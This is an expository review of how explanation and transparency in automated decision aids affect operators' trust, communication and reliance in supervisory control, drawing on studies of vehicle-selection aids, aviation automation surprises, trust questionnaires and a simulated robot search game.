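# How explanation affects trust in automation, communication with it and reliance on it in supervisory control

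## Supervising automation and the three outcomes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automation, watches it carry out the task and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, and so do operators in power stations and chemical plants. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied an early form in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, in which a person remotely directed semi-autonomous vehicles that searched the seabed and handled objects there.

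Supervisors will struggle to correct automation if they cannot tell why it acts as it does. Designers have therefore tried to build automation that offers explanations, meaning information about why it did, recommends or expects something. They hope explanations will help supervisors judge more accurately how much to trust the automation, exchange information with it more easily, and rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers have tested these hopes with mixed results, partly because a change in one outcome can be mistaken for a change in another.

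### One operator and several vehicles

For example, an operator at a desk might have several uninhabited vehicles (ones with nobody on board) to send on search missions. Some fly, some drive and some float. For each mission, a decision aid, which is software that compares the options, recommends which vehicle to send. The operator can accept the recommendation or reject it and send another vehicle. She can also ask why the aid recommended that vehicle, or override the automation and steer the vehicle herself.

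*Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* describes a US Army Research Laboratory programme of this kind, in which one operator controls several autonomous vehicles through a single software agent. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) details a simpler laboratory version built by a research group in Australia. In each mission, the operator compares two vehicles on how long they take to reach the search area, how easily others could discover them, and how much fuel they use. Lower is better on all three, and each mission gives these measures different weights. Weather and other conditions can raise or lower a vehicle's scores, but only if they lie on its path. An aid called the Recommender labels one vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. It was right on 80 per cent of missions.

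Suppose time carries 80 per cent of the weight, so the faster vehicle is the right choice. The aircraft needs 20 minutes and the ground vehicle 26. A thunderstorm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes, bringing its time to 34, so the operator should send the ground vehicle. If the aid leaves out the storm, or adds only 4 minutes for it and estimates 24, it will wrongly recommend the aircraft. If it adds 10 minutes and estimates 30, it will still correctly recommend the ground vehicle despite the error. Tatasciore and colleagues planted harmless errors like this last one in a tenth of the missions on which the aid gave accurate advice, to discourage participants from choosing Plan B as soon as they saw any wrong number.

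The participants had less freedom than a real supervisor. They could only choose Plan A or Plan B, although in one condition they could also decide, for each mission, whether to see a fuller display of the aid's calculations.

### Why supervising is hard

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what goes wrong when people supervise automation. Bainbridge wrote that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left to do the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate and to monitor the rest. As systems become more advanced, the operator's contribution may become more important, while the work does less to prepare anyone to make it.

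Operators who only supervise lose manual skill first. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again, yet must take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Knowledge also fades, since people retrieve quickly only what they use often. Manual operators keep an up-to-date mental picture of the process, and Bainbridge noted that some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. A supervisor who has to step in at once has no such picture.

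Monitoring the automation is no easier. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance experiments of 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. They can also make the operator keep a log, but people can copy down readings without taking them in.

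Bainbridge made an early argument for explainable automation, based on the difficulty of checking a computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot rework those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task, it is unclear how reliable that check is. Where an operator must check the details, Bainbridge wanted the computer to decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this made it less efficient. An operator who disagreed with a decision could then trace the steps back to find the point of disagreement.

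The vehicle operator faces all these difficulties. After a morning of good advice she has not weighed fuel against time for hours, and the one bad recommendation looks like all the others. Laboratory versions of the task only partly reproduce her situation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), novices practised 20 missions without the aid, and the whole session lasted two and a half hours, so their skills had little time to decay. Even the more reliable of the two aids gave inaccurate information on one mission in ten, which is far more often than the failures that worried Bainbridge.

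Supervision can also break down when every component works as its designers intended. An automation surprise, as Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define it, is a situation in which a flight crew is surprised by something that the automatic flight system did or failed to do. They drew on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies as well as on conversations with pilots, whose typical questions they paraphrase: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?", "How did I get into this mode?" (A mode is a setting that determines how the system behaves.)

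A surprise starts with a small mismatch between what the pilot expects and what the aircraft is set to do. It arises when the pilot makes a wrong entry, or when the system changes mode without a command, in response to its sensors and internal logic. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have too little time to recover.

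According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the feedback about its present and future activity is weak. A search vehicle could easily meet all three conditions. For example, it might reroute itself round bad weather when its operator did not know that it could, and her map might show its position but not its new route, so that she learns of the change only when the vehicle is late.

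Most surprises end harmlessly, because crews learn workarounds, avoid certain features and know when to switch the automation off. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) is about this adaptability, and argues that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability even though few of their solutions would work without it. But *Models of automation surprise*, a later field study, still counts surprises as a significant safety concern in aviation.

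Woods and Sarter also warn that situations demand more monitoring, attention and communication as trouble grows or the pace quickens, so any extra work an interface creates tends to come when the operator is least able to take it on. Explanations add such work because they take time to read.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the two opposite failures of supervision their usual names in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. (They had a further term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what this does to human performance.)

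Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a real case of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

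Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how common the fault is. Suppose an engine fault occurs on one mission in a thousand, and a warning light catches every fault but also comes on in 2 per cent of missions without a fault. Over a thousand missions, the operator will see about 21 warnings, of which 20 are false. She will understandably learn to ignore the light, although it is accurate by most standards.

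In experiments with decision aids, misuse and disuse have narrower meanings that apply to single decisions. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. In the thunderstorm mission, an operator who sends the aircraft because the aid left out the storm has misused the aid. If the storm is instead off both paths, the aid is right to leave it out and recommend the aircraft. An operator who sees the storm on the map, assumes that the aid missed it and sends the ground vehicle has disused the aid.

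The narrow definition makes errors easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to whether the operator behaved sensibly. An operator who accepts everything from an aid that is right on 80 per cent of missions will be right on 80 per cent and commit misuse on the other 20 per cent. If she would be right on only 70 per cent alone, and checking takes time she needs for other tasks, accepting everything may be her best policy. Gegoff and colleagues cite theorists who similarly argue that people adapt well when they check a historically reliable aid less. A high count of misuse is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, although it does show that the operator was not catching the aid's errors, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

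### Trust, communication and reliance

Trust is the supervisor's attitude that the automation will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the supervisor is vulnerable. Communication consists of the messages, questions, answers and instructions that the supervisor and automation exchange. Reliance is behaviour that leaves a task or decision to the automation.

The vehicle operator's trust is what she would report if asked about the aid, her communication is what she asks it and tells it, and her reliance shows in her choice of which vehicle to send. These three often do not change together.

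Suppose the aid has been wrong twice this morning and the operator no longer trusts it. A new mission leaves her 12 seconds, which is too little time to compare two vehicles on three capabilities. She sends Plan A, the aid's recommendation, because even a mediocre aid is right more often than a coin toss. An observer who saw only her choices would think she trusted the aid.

Time pressure affects how people use such an aid. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft had participants decide after either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit made their use of the aid less accurate and raised the workload they reported. This is consistent with the account above but does not confirm it, since less accurate use can mean accepting more bad advice, rejecting more good advice, or both. An older observation suggests the opposite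 of that account. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 comment by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Pressure can evidently lead people to rely on automation either more or less than their trust in it would suggest.

Conversely, an operator may question an aid that she trusts. She may have heard over the radio that a bridge on the ground vehicle's route is closed and want to know whether the aid's figures include the closure, or she may need reasons to justify her choice to a commander. When participants in a study by Tatasciore and colleagues could call up the fuller display, they did so on 41 per cent of missions, and more often on missions they perceived as difficult. Difficulty alone may lead people to ask for more information, whatever they think of the aid.

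Explanation can also improve reliance without a measured difference in trust. Gegoff and colleagues compared two displays, one of which gave more detail on how the aid had calculated its scores. With the more detailed display, participants both accepted correct advice and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate on 94 per cent of the relevant missions, against 88 per cent with the other display. Their ratings of trust in the aid did not differ, so measuring trust alone would not have shown the benefit of the extra detail. But when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments with this task, more detailed displays were associated with both higher trust and more accurate use of the aid.

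## What automation can explain and what explanation is expected to change

Researchers call displays like the more detailed one in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment transparent, but they also use the word for displays that show a battery level, a planned route or the chance of success. An experiment on transparency may therefore have tested something other than explanation. According to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the word also has two nearly opposite meanings. When an operator steers a distant robot, engineers call the system transparent if she can forget that it is there, whereas in supervisory control they call a system transparent if the operator can see its inner workings.

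### Six kinds of information

Suppose that in the thunderstorm mission the aid correctly makes the ground vehicle Plan A, because it will take 26 minutes and the aircraft 34. Its designers could give the operator any of these messages, the fifth of them during training:

| Kind of information | Message |
|---|---|
| Status | "Comparison finished. Plan A: ground vehicle. Plan B: aircraft." |
| Raw data | "Weight on time: 80 per cent. Aircraft: 20 minutes in clear weather. Ground vehicle: 26 minutes. Thunderstorm in grid square D4." |
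| Confidence estimate | "Plan A is 90 per cent likely to be the better plan on this mission." |
| Stated reliability | "Plan A has been the better plan on 80 per cent of missions." |
| Instruction before the task | "The aid adds a delay for bad weather only if the weather is on a vehicle's path. It has no information about closed roads." |
| Account of why | "Plan A is the ground vehicle because time matters most and the storm on the aircraft's path makes the aircraft 8 minutes slower." |

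Only the last message gives a reason for the recommendation. With the raw data, an operator can work out the reason herself by finding the storm on her map and adding its delay to the aircraft's time, but this takes effort and she may get it wrong. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, that experiments tacitly leave participants to explain things to themselves in this way. Participants who received no explanation may therefore have worked one out on their own.

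Confidence is easy to confuse with reliability, but the reliability figure covers all missions, while the confidence estimate concerns only the present one. Suppose the aid displays high confidence on half of its missions and low confidence on the other half, and is right on 95 per cent of the high-confidence missions and 65 per cent of the low-confidence ones. Its overall reliability is 80 per cent. Of the 20 errors it makes in 100 missions, 17 or 18 will fall in the low-confidence half, so the operator could catch most of them by checking only that half. She could not do this with the reliability figure alone. But neither figure shows her what to check in those missions, since low confidence might come from an old weather report or from two nearly equal scores.

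Instruction can include an explanation, but only a general one. Researchers call an explanation global if it covers how a system behaves in general and local if it covers a single decision. Mueller and colleagues want experimenters to take this difference into account. An operator who has learned that the aid counts only weather on a vehicle's path knows what to look for, but she still has to find out whether the aid has placed today's storm correctly.

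Some researchers define explanation more broadly. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) lists three common types. A feature attribution identifies the facts that influenced a decision, such as the storm. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one choice rather than another, like the last message in the table. A "confidence explanation" gives the system's certainty that it is right. A percentage alone gives no reason, so an experiment that adds only confidence figures has not tested whether reasons help.

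### Actions, reasons and predictions

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model is the scheme that experimenters have used most. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed it for agents, meaning software or robots that pursue goals with some independence. They adapted it from a 1995 theory by the psychologist Mica Endsley, in which a person who is aware of a situation perceives its elements, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The model sets out what an agent's display should contain to support each of these:

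- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The vehicle aid might display "Plan A sends the ground vehicle along the coast road".
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it considered, such as the storm on the aircraft's path.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the prediction is. The aid might display "Arrival in 26 minutes, give or take 3".

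A display can convey an agent's reasons without sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed design in which the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon it can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well it is equipped for the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the closest vehicle. They also advise designers to consider ranges instead of numerical probabilities, which people misread at the extremes. For example, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

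In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require displays to follow this order. An operator short of time might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). The 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, eight of which used the model, did not test this because they all added information cumulatively. If adding level 3 to levels 1 and 2 helps, such an experiment cannot show whether levels 1 and 3 would have been enough.

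The levels are also hard to separate. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on the model, describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, so participants in every condition saw part of the reason for its actions.

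### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen's framework, first published with Mark Neerincx and Myrthe Tielman in 2021, distinguishes transparency from explainability by whether the information includes causes. Transparency means disclosing something about the system, which answers a "what" question. Explainability means clarifying the disclosed information by giving its causes and its relations to other things, which answers "how" and "why" questions. Both can concern the system's goals, knowledge and actions, or matters outside its operation, such as the reasons for its design.

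Verhagen calls a system interpretable when people can draw their own conclusions from what it discloses, and understandable when they also know how the disclosed facts are related. In Verhagen's example, an agent that helps to rescue earthquake victims tells its human partner that it aims to save injured children first. The partner can interpret this, but may wrongly conclude that the area contains many children and few adults. If the agent adds that children are the most vulnerable, the partner knows the actual reason.

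The two schemes classify some messages differently. "The ground vehicle will arrive in 26 minutes" belongs to level 3 of the transparency model, the most advanced in Endsley's order, but Verhagen would call it disclosure. It would become an explanation if the aid added "because the coast road avoids the storm". "The aid considered the storm and both vehicles' fuel limits" belongs to level 2, since it lists constraints. Verhagen would also call this disclosure, because it does not connect the constraints to the choice. "The aid has no data on closed roads because its designers expected to use it in open country" is an explanation for Verhagen, but it has no obvious place among the three levels.

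Verhagen makes the same point about a related framework by Sanneman and Shah, which is also based on situation awareness and counts all three kinds of information as explanation. The disagreement affects how experiments are interpreted. If participants do better when a display adds predicted arrival times, the result supports level 3 of the transparency model but is not evidence that giving reasons helps. Verhagen then compared disclosing with explaining in a simulated search-and-rescue task.

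### How explanation is expected to work

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to calibrate the operator's trust, so that she uses the automation when she should and performance improves. Each of these steps can fail separately, and explanation could also change reliance and communication without changing trust.

The chain depends on the operator's understanding of the automation. Chen and colleagues expect operators who see an agent's actions, reasons and predictions to understand it better, and Verhagen expects clarifying to achieve more than disclosing alone. An operator who has read the aid's explanations should therefore predict its recommendations on a new mission, such as one where the storm lies beside the aircraft's path, better than someone who saw only recommendations. If she does not, the explanations have not improved her understanding, even if she found them clear.

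Evidence that explanation improves situation awareness is mixed. Nine of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed measured it, and they found either an improvement or no effect. One of Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators came close to isolating the effect of explanation. Operators reported better awareness when spoken messages identified the failed equipment and the reason it failed than when they identified only the equipment. However, the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that this rating scale measures confidence more than awareness. In another experiment, a robot's messages described what it saw and did, either with or without a purpose such as avoiding a collision. Awareness did not differ, but even the messages without a purpose linked the action to a cause ("so I am turning left").

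Predictions may also help people understand an automated system's reasoning. Participants in the infantry robot experiment understood the robot's reasoning better when the display added predictions than when it showed only the lower levels. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

Better understanding should in turn calibrate trust. Lee and See proposed that trust rests on what the operator knows about the automation's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect transparency simply to raise trust, since an operator who learns that the aid often leaves out storms should trust it less. If operators understood an aid better but trusted a poor aid as much as a good one, that would count against this path. A rise in average trust is no evidence either way unless the experimenter also knows how good the aid was. Mueller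 and colleagues accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but only as a consequence of understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make. An explanation that raised trust without improving understanding would fail by this standard.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that operators can come to trust a less reliable agent more when it shows how uncertain it is, because they learn that it can identify its own limits. An operator could therefore sensibly report high trust in the agent and still reject many of its recommendations.

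The last step is from trust to reliance. Lee and See, like Parasuraman and Riley before them, held that too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. If operators with very different levels of trust relied on the same aid equally often under the same conditions, that would be evidence against this claim. Testing it requires measuring trust separately from operators' choices. Chen and colleagues do not separate them in a table that equates accepting accurate advice with calibrated trust and accepting inaccurate advice with overtrust. Under that definition trust and reliance always match, so an operator who chose between Plan A and Plan B by tossing a coin would be classed as showing "calibrated trust" on half of her missions.

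Explanation can also change reliance directly, by giving evidence about the case at hand. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to trace a computer's steps to the point of disagreement, and Chen and colleagues also expect transparency to inform the decision to intervene. Suppose the aid recommends the aircraft and explains that the storm will add 4 minutes, but the operator's weather report gives 14. She can reject this recommendation without changing her opinion of the aid, which has been right all morning. Gegoff and colleagues found that a more detailed display improved use of the aid without a measured difference in trust. This is consistent with a direct effect on reliance, although a questionnaire can miss small changes in trust.

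If explanation works in this direct way, operators should catch more errors on missions where the explanation exposes the mistake than on missions where the explanation looks sound. An equal improvement on both would suggest a more general change, such as greater caution, and no improvement on the first would be evidence against a direct effect. The same effect could also do harm, because an aid that fails to account for the storm can still give a plausible reason for sending the aircraft, and an operator who reads it may not check further.

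Finally, explanation may change what the supervisor needs to ask or tell the automation. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that shows the operator the three constraints it planned around. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters, so she tells the agent to ignore it. Without the explanation, she might not have realised there was anything to correct. Mueller and colleagues similarly treat explanation as a dialogue in which both sides build shared knowledge and repair it when it breaks down.

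If supervisors asked the same questions and gave the same instructions with or without explanations, that would be evidence against this path. But counting messages could miss an effect, because an explanation might make messages more useful without changing their number. For example, given an explanation, the vehicle operator might send "Ignore fuel, there is a tanker at the search area" instead of asking "Why the ground vehicle?"

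### Reading time and workload

Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise with the amount of information on a display, because the operator has more to read and process. An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs 10 seconds to read a 40-word explanation. That leaves her 15 seconds if she has 25 seconds to decide, as in the easier condition of Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, but only 2 seconds if she has 12.

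But explanation could also save work. The operator has to judge the automation's performance anyway, and van de Merwe and colleagues point out that displaying the relevant facts may spare her from holding them in memory. Chen and colleagues thought a display could offset part of the added work by doing calculations for her, such as estimating the chance of success.

To see whether transparency increases or reduces workload, van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on safety-critical work published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, just over half of them on military tasks. Only two found that transparency increased workload. In one, the evidence was that participants' eyes rested longer on displays with more symbols. In the other, people supervising a robot reported more workload, mainly on the questionnaire's scale for physical demand.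 The researchers attributed this increase to the extra text. The other experiments that reported on workload found no change or a reduction.

The effects of transparency depended on what participants had to do. In six experiments they responded to an agent's proposals, as the vehicle operator does. None of these found a change in workload, and most of those that measured correct acceptance and rejection found an improvement. Responses were slower in one experiment, faster in two and no different in another. In five experiments participants supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, and transparency tended to improve performance with little or no added workload. In the remaining six they only monitored, and the effects were unclear.

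Workload ratings may not reflect the extra time spent reading explanations, because a person who takes longer over each decision may not feel busier. The experiment with several uninhabited vehicles found slower responses but no change in workload. When Skraaning and Jamieson gave nuclear operators separate displays of what plant-wide automation was doing, the operators reported no more workload but detected fewer deviations in the process, perhaps because watching the automation drew their attention from the plant. When the same researchers put information about the automation next to the components it controlled, workload fell and performance improved.

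The review is therefore stronger evidence that transparency need not overload people than that explanations add no workload or delay. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A small experiment that finds no difference in workload may have missed one. The studies reported their statistics too inconsistently for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine them. Many of the displays added icons or colours, which take less time to read than sentences. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment outside the review's sample in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and performance but slowed decisions and raised workload.

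More recent work still treats workload as a problem. Verhagen concludes from earlier studies that transparent and explainable agents often improve awareness, trust and performance but can increase workload. One remedy is to leave out what the operator already knows. For example, an operator who has seen the storm on her map needs to know only whether the aid has taken it into account. Mueller and colleagues note that explaining what someone already understands can also mislead her, because she may infer that she has misunderstood it.

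Another remedy is to vary the amount of explanation. Tatasciore and colleagues let participants call up the fuller display when they wanted it. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, and propose that the system should choose what to explain, and when, from estimates of the operator's state. They hope this would reduce overload and help operators take over in time. So far it is a design proposal, and it has a drawback because a display that changes without a command gives the operator one more piece of automation to keep track of.

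## Trust as an attitude, and whether explanation changes it

The earlier definition of trust comes from Lee and See, and many other automation researchers use it. Each of its four parts (an attitude, a goal, uncertainty and vulnerability) limits what researchers can claim to have measured in an experiment on explanation.

Calling trust an attitude separates it from behaviour. Other researchers had defined it as an expectation, as a willingness to depend on somebody, or as actually depending on them. Lee and See relate these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the vehicle operator may believe that the aid handles storms well, trust it for that reason, and intend to accept its next recommendation. If her commander then orders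 her to send the other vehicle, her behaviour changes without any change in her trust. Lee and See warn that researchers who define trust as behaviour may confuse the effects of trust with those of workload or of an operator's confidence in her own skill.

Trust also depends on the operator's goal. She may trust the aid to get a vehicle to the search area quickly, but not to get it there unseen if the aid has poor data on how easily others could spot it. Trust is relevant only when she depends on the aid for something.

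Explanation can make trust better founded, but it can also make trust less necessary by reducing uncertainty. Lee and See think that trust guides people when automation is too complex for them to understand completely. If an explanation let the operator check everything, she would therefore have little need for trust. Once she had confirmed the storm's position, the delay and the arithmetic, she would accept Plan A because she knew it was right.

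Vulnerability means that the person has something to lose, and experimenters find this hard to reproduce. Someone who reads about a robot on a web page loses nothing if the robot makes a mistake. When asked to rate their trust, they may instead be rating how competent the robot looks.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See name three grounds for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. (The "why" in purpose concerns the designers' intentions, so it is different from the reason for a particular recommendation.)

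The operator mainly learns about process from an explanation of why the aid chose the ground vehicle. She learns that the aid put most weight on time and added a delay for the storm. She does not learn how often such choices turn out well, which she could learn from a reliability figure or from experience, or what the designers built the aid for, which training usually covers.

However, people infer one ground for trust from another. An operator who sees sensible reasoning may conclude that the aid performs well, and one who has seen it perform well may assume that its reasoning is sensible. Either inference can be wrong. For example, the aid might reason perfectly from a weather report that is six hours old. Its explanation would then raise the operator's opinion of its performance without giving her any evidence of how well it performs.

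Lee and See also argue that trust is more stable when it rests on several grounds. Suppose the operator knows only that the aid has usually been right. If the aid then makes several errors in one morning, she loses her only reason to trust it. If she also knows that it failed because its weather feed was down, she has a reason to trust it again once the feed returns.

People do not always weigh such information carefully. Lee and See argue that they also judge automation by its category and reputation, and react emotionally when it violates their expectations. They think these emotions influence analysis more than the reverse. They cite a 1995 experiment on warnings, to which people tend to respond more slowly after false alarms. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect, although the warnings had not improved. A fluent explanation might raise trust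 in much the same way, by making the automation seem well made.

### Why higher trust can be worse trust

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the automation's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

Suppose three operators estimate how many of the next 100 missions the aid will get right. The first says 60, the second 80 and the third 95, and the true figure is 80. (An estimate like this is only part of trust, but unlike a rating from 1 to 7, it is on the same scale as the aid's capability.) The third operator trusts the aid most, but she expects 5 errors and will get about 20. An explanation that raised the first operator's estimate to 80 would make her trust more accurate, while one that raised the second's to 95 would make hers less accurate.

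Lee and See use two further terms, resolution and specificity, to describe finer kinds of mismatch. Resolution is how well differences in trust match differences in capability. If one aid is right on 80 per cent of missions and another on 95 per cent, but operators trust them almost equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the automation, or the automation's capability at a particular time.

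Trust may become more specific without its average changing. Suppose the aid is right on 95 per cent of missions in clear weather and 65 per cent in storms, and half the missions have storms. An operator who always expects 80 per cent is right on average, but she trusts the aid too little in clear weather and too much in storms. If explanations taught her to expect 95 and 65 per cent, her trust would be more useful for deciding when to rely on the aid, but its average would still be 80 per cent.

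Experienced supervisors seem to develop this specific kind of trust. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. The controllers' tools include one that warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller recalled that at least half of the conflicts it might show for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another thought a tool was right about 90 per cent of the time but had learned where to be careful: "Just watch this and not fully trust it." The controllers had learned the tools' limits by using them and swapping experiences with colleagues. Procter and Rouncefield hope that explanations will help controllers learn the limits of new software in the same way, by connecting its behaviour to the circumstances in which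 it occurs.

### Harmless mistakes

*Trust in Automation: Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports the classic experiments on how trust changes during supervision. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which they could run a pump automatically or by hand, and rated their trust in the automation. Their ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

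When operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also came to trust another function of the same component less, but they did not lose trust in a separate component. Operators also used automation more when they trusted it, although this correlation does not show which caused the other.

Reacting to a harmless fault can be reasonable, because a pump that misses its target may cause harm the next time. But if the plant has run well for weeks, the fault is only weak evidence about the pump, and an operator who reacts strongly to it will end up trusting a good controller too little.

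If Muir and Moray's result carries over to decision aids, showing an operator more of an aid's workings gives her more chances to lose trust in it, even over errors that make no difference to her choice. For example, the vehicle aid can add too little time for a storm, as in the thunderstorm mission, and still recommend the right vehicle. An operator who sees only the recommendation will think the aid did well, but one who also sees the calculation will notice the mistake.

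According to Lee and See, Muir and Moray's experiments also showed that operators' trust in automation depended most on faith at the start, and on predictability later. Muir had predicted the opposite order, as in close relationships, where people judge predictability first and develop faith later. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, so information given before a task can create trust before people have seen the automation do anything.

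### What trust questionnaires measure

Most experimenters measure trust by asking participants to rate how much they agree with a set of statements and averaging the ratings. The statements can differ widely between questionnaires.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) presents a trust questionnaire in which participants rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and others are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". To develop them, the researchers first asked people how closely various words were related to trust and distrust, then based the statements on the results.

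Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, instead started from Lee and See's theory. They grouped their statements into performance, process and purpose. The statements cover, for example, whether the automation performs reliably, whether the person understands how it behaves, and whether they would believe its advice when unsure.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues presented a shorter questionnaire specifically for explainable systems. Agreeing with one of its eight statements, "I am wary of the tool", counts against trust. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022) used the questionnaire in an experiment with a simulated rescue robot. Participants rated their confidence in the robot, their wariness of it, how much they liked it, and its predictability, reliability,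 safety, efficiency and performance. Their trust score was the average of these eight ratings.

All three questionnaires cover reliability, but they differ enough that an explanation could change one score without changing another. If explanations take time to read, people may rate the system as less efficient, which would lower their score on Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire even if they still expected the system to be right. The statement about deception in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire hardly applies to an aid that adds up travel times. A more serious difficulty is that Chancey and colleagues' process group includes understanding as part of trust, so an explanation that makes people feel they understand the automation will raise their trust score even if they do not expect it to perform any better.

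Researchers often check whether participants answer the statements in a questionnaire consistently with each other. This is useful, but people might also answer consistently because they generally like the system. Comparing two measures is more informative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured trust with both Hoffman and colleagues' questionnaire and a single statement, "I trust the autonomous system". When converted to a scale out of 10, the two measures differed by at least 2 points for 27 of 131 participants. Winikoff treated these answers as inconsistent and excluded the 27 participants, all of whom had passed two attention checks. Some may still have answered carelessly, but a person can also reasonably trust a system without finding it fast or likeable.

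Trust ratings reflect the person as well as the system. In the same experiment, participants who generally trusted technology more also gave higher trust scores to the two systems they read about, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.38. Small groups can therefore differ in trust because one happens to contain more people who readily trust technology.

### When a faulty robot explains itself

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations in an online game. Each participant worked with a simulated robot to search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant could then spend time putting on protective gear or go straight in. Anyone who met danger without the gear was killed in the game, and the team had to start the town again. Participants therefore had something to lose,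 if only time, and they learned whether the robot was right each time they entered a building.

One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when gunmen were inside. These errors affected about one decision in six.

Some participants received only the robot's verdict. Others also received either its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") or its observations, meaning what its weapons sensor, camera and microphone had each detected. The researchers analysed 140 participants, each of whom played three missions with the same robot. The table gives their average trust in the robot's ability, on a scale from 1 to 7.

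| Robot | Verdict only | With confidence | With observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Faulty camera | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

Neither kind of message made a statistically significant difference to trust in the robot that was always right. Participants already rated their trust in it at 6.39 out of 7 without any explanation, so there was little room for improvement. But both kinds raised trust in the faulty robot by almost 2 points.

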